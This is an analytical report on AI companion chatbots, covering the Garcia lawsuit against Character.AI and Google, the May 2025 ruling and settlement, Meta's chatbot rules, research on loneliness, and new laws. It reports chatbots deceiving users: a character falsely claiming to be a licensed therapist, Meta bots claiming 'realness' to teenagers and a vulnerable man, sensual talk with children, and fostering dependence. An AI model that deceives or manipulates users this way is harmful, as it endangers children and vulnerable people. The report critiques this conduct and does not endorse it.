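Harris claimed on the show that Character.AI's slides for investors said the company wanted to replace "your mom" rather than Google. No such slide appears to be public, but Shazeer did use the line. *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023) quotes him introducing it as a joke and quickly adding, "We don't want to replace anybody's mom." Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that he had bragged about it on podcasts, and cited a *Times* podcast from February 2023 (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

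Shazeer evidently liked the joke enough to repeat it, but it is poor evidence of a plan to displace parents. Wang's post is better evidence for Harris's broader point. She wrote that the platform had to establish a kind of connection, empathy and trust that people could previously get only from one another.

The other claim was that Mark Zuckerberg told his team to build companions that would have sensual conversations with eight-year-olds. Harris added that Zuckerberg had not actively wanted this, but that Meta's more guarded companions had grown too slowly and Zuckerberg was determined not to lose again as he had to TikTok.

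Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules in August 2025. According to After Babel, Meta's legal and public policy teams and its chief ethicist had approved the 200-page document, which explicitly allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. A Meta spokesperson said the document did not reflect company policy. That April, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported, citing employees, that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits and complained of having missed out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta disputed the account. There is good evidence for the permissive rules and some evidence that Zuckerberg pushed for looser limits, but none that he ordered sensual conversations with young children.

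According to Tech Policy Press, Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained the rules, also told the story of a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to travel to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was real. Two weeks later Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI, which it found regularly misled teenagers with claims of "realness". In October Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, though not its general assistant.

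Segall's podcast, Mostly Human, has added little first-hand reporting on companions from Meta or xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. No episode up to mid-May 2026 was devoted to them, and the claims about Meta's companions in the May 7 episode came from Harris. Segall has paid more attention to OpenAI, through her own use of ChatGPT, an interview with OpenAI's chief executive and the MIT research. Pataranutaporn told her that GPT-5 did better than the previous version in his group's safety tests. Some users wanted the previous version back because it had allowed a deeper relationship.

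### The case for AI friends

Shazeer defended companion chatbots by pointing to the number of people who have nobody to talk to. "There are billions of lonely people out here," he told Wang, and he called this "a very, very cool problem". He argued that entertainment already consists of imaginary friends who don't know their audience exists. On No Priors, he said that dogs give people great emotional support even though they have a poor command of language. He also said it was "just terrific" to see people using his product for emotional support. Wang reported that one user credited a character with persuading them not to drop out of high school.

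The fair comparison for such a user may be with having no one, which is a serious point in Shazeer's favour, but his argument for moving fast is much weaker. He told Wang that a chatbot doctor would take a long time to launch because it must not give false information, whereas "friends you can do really fast", since a friend is entertainment and can make things up. He asked what standard anyone would apply to a comic book. But he already knew that people were relying on the product for more than entertainment. He had said earlier on No Priors that many users were lonely or troubled, and that people posted about a video game character being their new therapist.

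Segall accepts part of the case for these products. She told Harris that many people cannot afford a therapist and that AI could widen access to therapy and medical information. In April she had interviewed Neil Parikh, the chief executive of Slingshot AI, for Mostly Human's *The AI Therapist Will See You Now*. Slingshot makes Ash, a chatbot designed specifically for mental health. The company developed it over 18 months with 50,000 test users and raised $93 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, according to Tech Brew (2025). Parikh told the publication that he wanted to ease the shortage of therapists and hoped Ash might eventually help some people with depression, anxiety or isolation.

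Slingshot describes Ash more modestly in material published by the FDA, which regulates medical products in the United States. The company states there that Ash is not designed to treat disorders, handle crises or replace professional help. It says people who need more support should see a professional, but that advice is little use to someone who turned to Ash because none was available. Ash discloses that it is an AI and does not claim to hold a licence, so it avoids the deception Segall found on Character.AI.

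Harris would also change how such a chatbot talks. He told Segall that it could offer reflective exercises or cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts, without claiming to feel their pain. That would probably reduce the attachment, but it might also reduce the benefit, because much of the relief in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments came from feeling heard.

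### Heavy use and well-being

Studies of regular users give less support than the short experiments do to Shazeer's idea of chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed 413,509 messages donated by 244 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, but those who did reported lower well-being. The association was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed more about themselves or had little human support, though these are the people such a remedy should help most. The survey doesn't establish whether the chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought out chatbots.

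The MIT and OpenAI experiment also could not show whether heavy use caused harm. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness could have led to the heavy use. Because every group used a chatbot, the experiment could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

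Pataranutaporn told Segall that companion chatbots are like junk food, which stops hunger without providing much nourishment. His explanation fits both the short-term relief and the poorer well-being of regular users, but testing it would take a long experiment in which some lonely people use a companion and others do not.

These studies are also mostly about adults, while Segall's strongest fears are about children. Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions and that half used them regularly, as Fortune (2025) reported, but those figures don't measure harm. Segall argues that teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning what a relationship is. Results from adults can't settle whether she is right.

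Pataranutaporn's group has also been testing how the chatbots behave. He told Segall that models had become less likely to encourage self-harm, and that those whose makers had been sued had improved considerably. They still handled conversations about anorexia and psychosis poorly, and when people used them more and more, he rarely saw the models discourage it.

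## Who should answer for the harm

Segall puts most of the responsibility on companies and the incentives they work under. In her May 2026 conversation with Harris, she linked the typing dots to competition for users, since a company that wants more users will add the dots if they make its chatbot seem more human and attract more people. She asked Harris which laws he wanted but did not propose any herself. She also wants founders to explain themselves to the people who live with their products, a more personal demand that she made in her memoir as well.

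### Segall's questions to Sam Altman

She had made that demand of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a month earlier, in Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. She told him that they were both raising young boys, but "in a sense you're raising my son, too". Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her* reports that he replied that he hoped she didn't let her son use AI yet. She said she absolutely did not. Altman said his own son would not use it "for a while", and in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) he adds that he would rather be "on the late end of what's reasonable".

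He was asked about his company but answered as a parent. His answer also concerns very small children, whom parents can keep away from devices. Sewell was 14, and his parents had checked his phone but missed Character.AI.

Altman was more forthcoming about incentives. OpenAI had just closed Sora, its app for AI-generated videos, and he said the reason was a shortage of computing power. The company had also considered moving Sora into ChatGPT but decided against it, partly because the move would have led to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". Business Today's *I felt terrible said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) reports his concern that the feature could encourage addictive use, as social media does. Altman accepts Segall's premise that a product can lead its maker to make bad decisions. But OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that companies will hold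 back voluntarily, because it needed the computing power for other things anyway.

In Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview*, Segall says she challenged Altman on OpenAI's efforts to curb state legislation in the name of innovation. She had spent many hours with people targeted by sexual deepfakes whose only recourse was state law, because Congress had been slow to act. "I think we disagree on this," Altman told her. He also said that governments should be more powerful than AI companies, though he was defending OpenAI's deal with the US military at the time. These views are consistent if he wants one federal law instead of fifty state ones, but victims may wait a long time for it. It took Congress until 2025 to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

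The exchanges that Segall, Fox News and iHeartMedia chose to quote do not mention deaths linked to ChatGPT. In the May episode, Harris brought up one of these deaths, that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and said his team had advised on such cases.

### Harris's proposals

Harris told Mostly Human that policy has to "bind that incentive", so that companies stop competing to build the most manipulative product. A company that drops the typing dots on its own may lose users to a rival that keeps the dots, but a rule for every company removes that disadvantage. He wants rules against anthropomorphic design, including the dots, chatbots' claims to be licensed therapists, and attempts to dole out self-esteem to users. He also wants tutoring software to stick to its subject instead of doubling as a therapist and confidant.

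He also called for "self-updating guardrails", because Congress moves far more slowly than the technology. He said lawmakers should go beyond preventing suicides, by asking what healthy socialisation looks like and having companies design for it.

The design rules are the most useful part, because a regulator can check whether an app shows typing dots or lets a character claim a licence. The self-updating guardrails are much vaguer, and Harris did not say whether an agency, a court or the companies themselves would update them. Preventing suicide is a clear goal, but people disagree about what healthy socialisation is, and a government that defined it would have considerable power over ordinary conversation.

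### Garcia's complaint and Section 230

On October 22, 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in Orlando. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), relies mainly on product liability, the existing law that makes a maker answer for injuries caused by a defective product or a failure to warn. Under the strict form of that law, she had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death, but not that anyone had been careless.

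The complaint alleges that the design was unsafe for children and that a safer one was feasible at little or no extra cost. It also alleges that the company failed to warn children and parents of dangers that only the defendants knew about. Garcia added claims for negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. The unjust enrichment claim is that the company profited from Sewell's subscription and personal data. She renounced any user agreement he might have accepted, so that the company could not hold her to its terms.

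She wanted changes to the app as well as damages. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* lists content filters, limits on training models with children's data, and warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors.

The complaint also tried to preempt a defense under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The law does not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that *another* "information content provider" supplied, so it protects a social network when one user defames another. But on Character.AI, the company's own model wrote the replies to Sewell. The complaint therefore states that the app is not social media, does not run on third-party content and is itself an information content provider.

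Users make most characters and write their descriptions, so a company could argue that whoever wrote a description supplied part of what the character later said. That argument would be weak for the messages in this case, because a short description may establish that a character is a queen in love, but it does not contain the reply she will give to a particular boy months later. Garcia alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

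The defendants do not appear to have relied on Section 230 at this stage. The May 2025 ruling describes their main arguments as free speech and the claim that the app is not a product, and mentions no Section 230 defence. The case therefore did not settle whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words.

### Why Garcia sued Google

On August 2, 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Google licensed Character.AI's language model and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and several of their colleagues in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Because that deal could not have caused his death, Garcia's lawyers had to show that Google was involved earlier.

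Garcia's lawyers argued that the technology began at Google, where the founders had worked on chatbots and managers refused to release one, citing safety and fairness. The founders left in November 2021 and started Character.AI. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised processors. The complaint also alleges that everyone understood the founders had to leave Google to get around its safety rules. It makes that allegation "upon information and belief", which means the lawyers believed it but did not yet claim direct knowledge. Harris told Segall's audience much the same story as fact.

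A Character.AI spokeswoman told Insurance Journal (2025) that there was "no ongoing relationship" with Google. Even if true, that would not rebut a claim about how the product was created.

### The free speech defence and the May 2025 ruling

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and let most of the case continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway made no finding that the app had harmed Sewell.

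The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why the comparison held. Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model makes the decision.

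Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, thinks this is plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. He notes that the defendants relied on listeners' rights, which let them avoid saying whether they had published the words. The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

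Goldman's argument is stronger. A reader can learn from, enjoy or be misled by a paragraph without knowing whether a person wrote it. But treating the output as speech would not have ended the case, since the law already punishes some speech, such as fraud. The court would still have had to decide whether this speech, sent to a 14-year-old, was fully protected.

Conway's ruling on product liability matters more for other families. Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but she held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of design choices included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. A Florida court had earlier treated the Lyft app similarly after a driver, allegedly distracted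 by it, hit someone.

Goldman calls the line between design and expression illusory, and he is right about some of the features that worry Segall most. Age checks and typing dots are clearly part of the design. But the mannerisms in the case also included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are text, as is a false claim to be a licensed therapist. A rule that covered the dots but not the text would exclude that false claim, which is more dangerous than the dots. Goldman goes too far, though, when he says that an app can never be defective for lacking age checks because the Constitution forbids the government to require them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision does not settle whether the government can require them for chatbots, but it shows that the Constitution does not forbid all such requirements.

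Conway also allowed the deceptive practices claim to go forward and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real but, as Conway noted, had not specifically alleged that he thought the therapist character was licensed. Segall's test of the psychologist character therefore shows a danger to other users more than it explains his death.

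She allowed two theories against Google. One treated Google as a component maker, which can be liable if it substantially helps to build a part into a product and so makes the product defective. Merely publishing research that Character.AI later used would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and processors the app could not run without. The other theory was that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Evidence would have to show whether Google knew of a defect in the app. Goldman rightly objects that Google's doubts about a chatbot in 2021 don't prove that it did, because someone might have fixed the problem before the app came out the following year.

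The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally, and that question was also unresolved. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on it and said the founders could raise the argument again.

### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and others over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers.

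Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared the blame. No appeals court reviewed Conway's views on speech and products. Other judges can cite her reasoning but do not have to follow it. A settlement can give a family money and end the litigation years earlier than a trial would. But the public loses the internal documents and sworn testimony that a trial might have brought out, which were the evidence missing from the claims about Google.

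### Character.AI's changes for minors

Character.AI began changing the app before Garcia sued. Until August 2024, app stores listed it as suitable for children 12 and over, according to the ruling. Around the time of the lawsuit, the company added a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide prevention hotline when they wrote about self-harm, and it promised clearer disclaimers and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers, followed by the weekly report for parents.

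These measures left the basic product in place, since a 14-year-old could still have an open-ended relationship with a character. Then, on October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and cap their use at two hours a day until then. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told The Media Brain in 2026 that minors can still use the app for stories and books, but that anyone who wants to chat must be verified as an adult.

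The ban depends on age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for it, checking identity papers or estimating it from behaviour. Character.AI said it would combine its own estimates with outside verification services. Asking is not enough, because in ParentsTogether Action's test a fictional 12-year-old got in by claiming to be 13. That test came before the ban, so it doesn't show how well the new checks work. A fair test would have to repeat it with many such accounts and count how many reached a chat. It would also have to count the adults wrongly locked out, because a system that locked out half of them would not last long, even if it stopped every child.

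Anand believes Apple and Google's app stores should be the first safeguard. A single check there would spare families from proving a child's age to every app. But it would miss anyone who used Character.AI in a web browser, and it would shift some responsibility to companies that did not make the characters.

He also supports the GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would ban AI companions for all minors. The bill would change little for Character.AI, which now has its own ban, and it would stop competitors from picking up the teenagers the company turned away. It is also the kind of industry-wide rule that Harris asked for. Anand now describes Character.AI as an entertainment business, a cross between Roblox, TikTok and Wattpad. Roblox and TikTok are themselves known for being hard for young people to stop using.

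Segall did not mention the ban in the May 2026 episode, about six months after it took effect. She again described her old test of the psychologist character, and a parent listening could easily conclude that the app still offered such chats to children. None of her podcast's episode titles up to mid-May were about the company's changes either. This omission matters because the ban is the largest concession Character.AI has made on the problem she helped to publicise.

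### Later lawsuits, new laws and Segall's influence

Soon after Garcia sued, two other families filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) against the same defendants in Texas that December. At a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, Doe (2025), a mother from East Texas, described herself as the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company over harm to a child. Garcia also testified.

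Days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. In October, California adopted SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and they must have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue the operator.

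SB 243 directly addresses some of what Segall found, but a notice may do little if the character then contradicts it, as the psychologist character did in her test.

In 2026, after the families had settled, states took chatbot companies to court. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had practised medicine unlawfully. The company declined to discuss the suit but said that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over the marketing of ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press report of June 1 carried on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI. States can settle too, but a judgment in one of these cases may resolve questions that Garcia's left open.

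Segall's role is hard to measure and could easily be exaggerated. Her interview came out two days after Garcia filed her complaint, so it can't have prompted the lawsuit. Official concern also predates the interview, since the complaint opens with a letter from a year earlier in which 54 attorneys general warned about AI and children. When Garcia (2025) made her case against the company to the Senate, she supported it with court filings and Shazeer's interviews on other people's shows.

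The best evidence that Segall's interview had an effect would be a lawmaker, lawyer or family naming it as a reason for acting. Without such evidence, the lawsuit is the more likely cause of what followed, because it gave other lawyers a legal theory to copy and put the company at risk of paying damages. *The New York Times* gave the story its first large audience. Segall let Garcia tell it at length in her own voice, which probably reached parents who would never read a legal complaint. Garcia herself then took the story to Congress.
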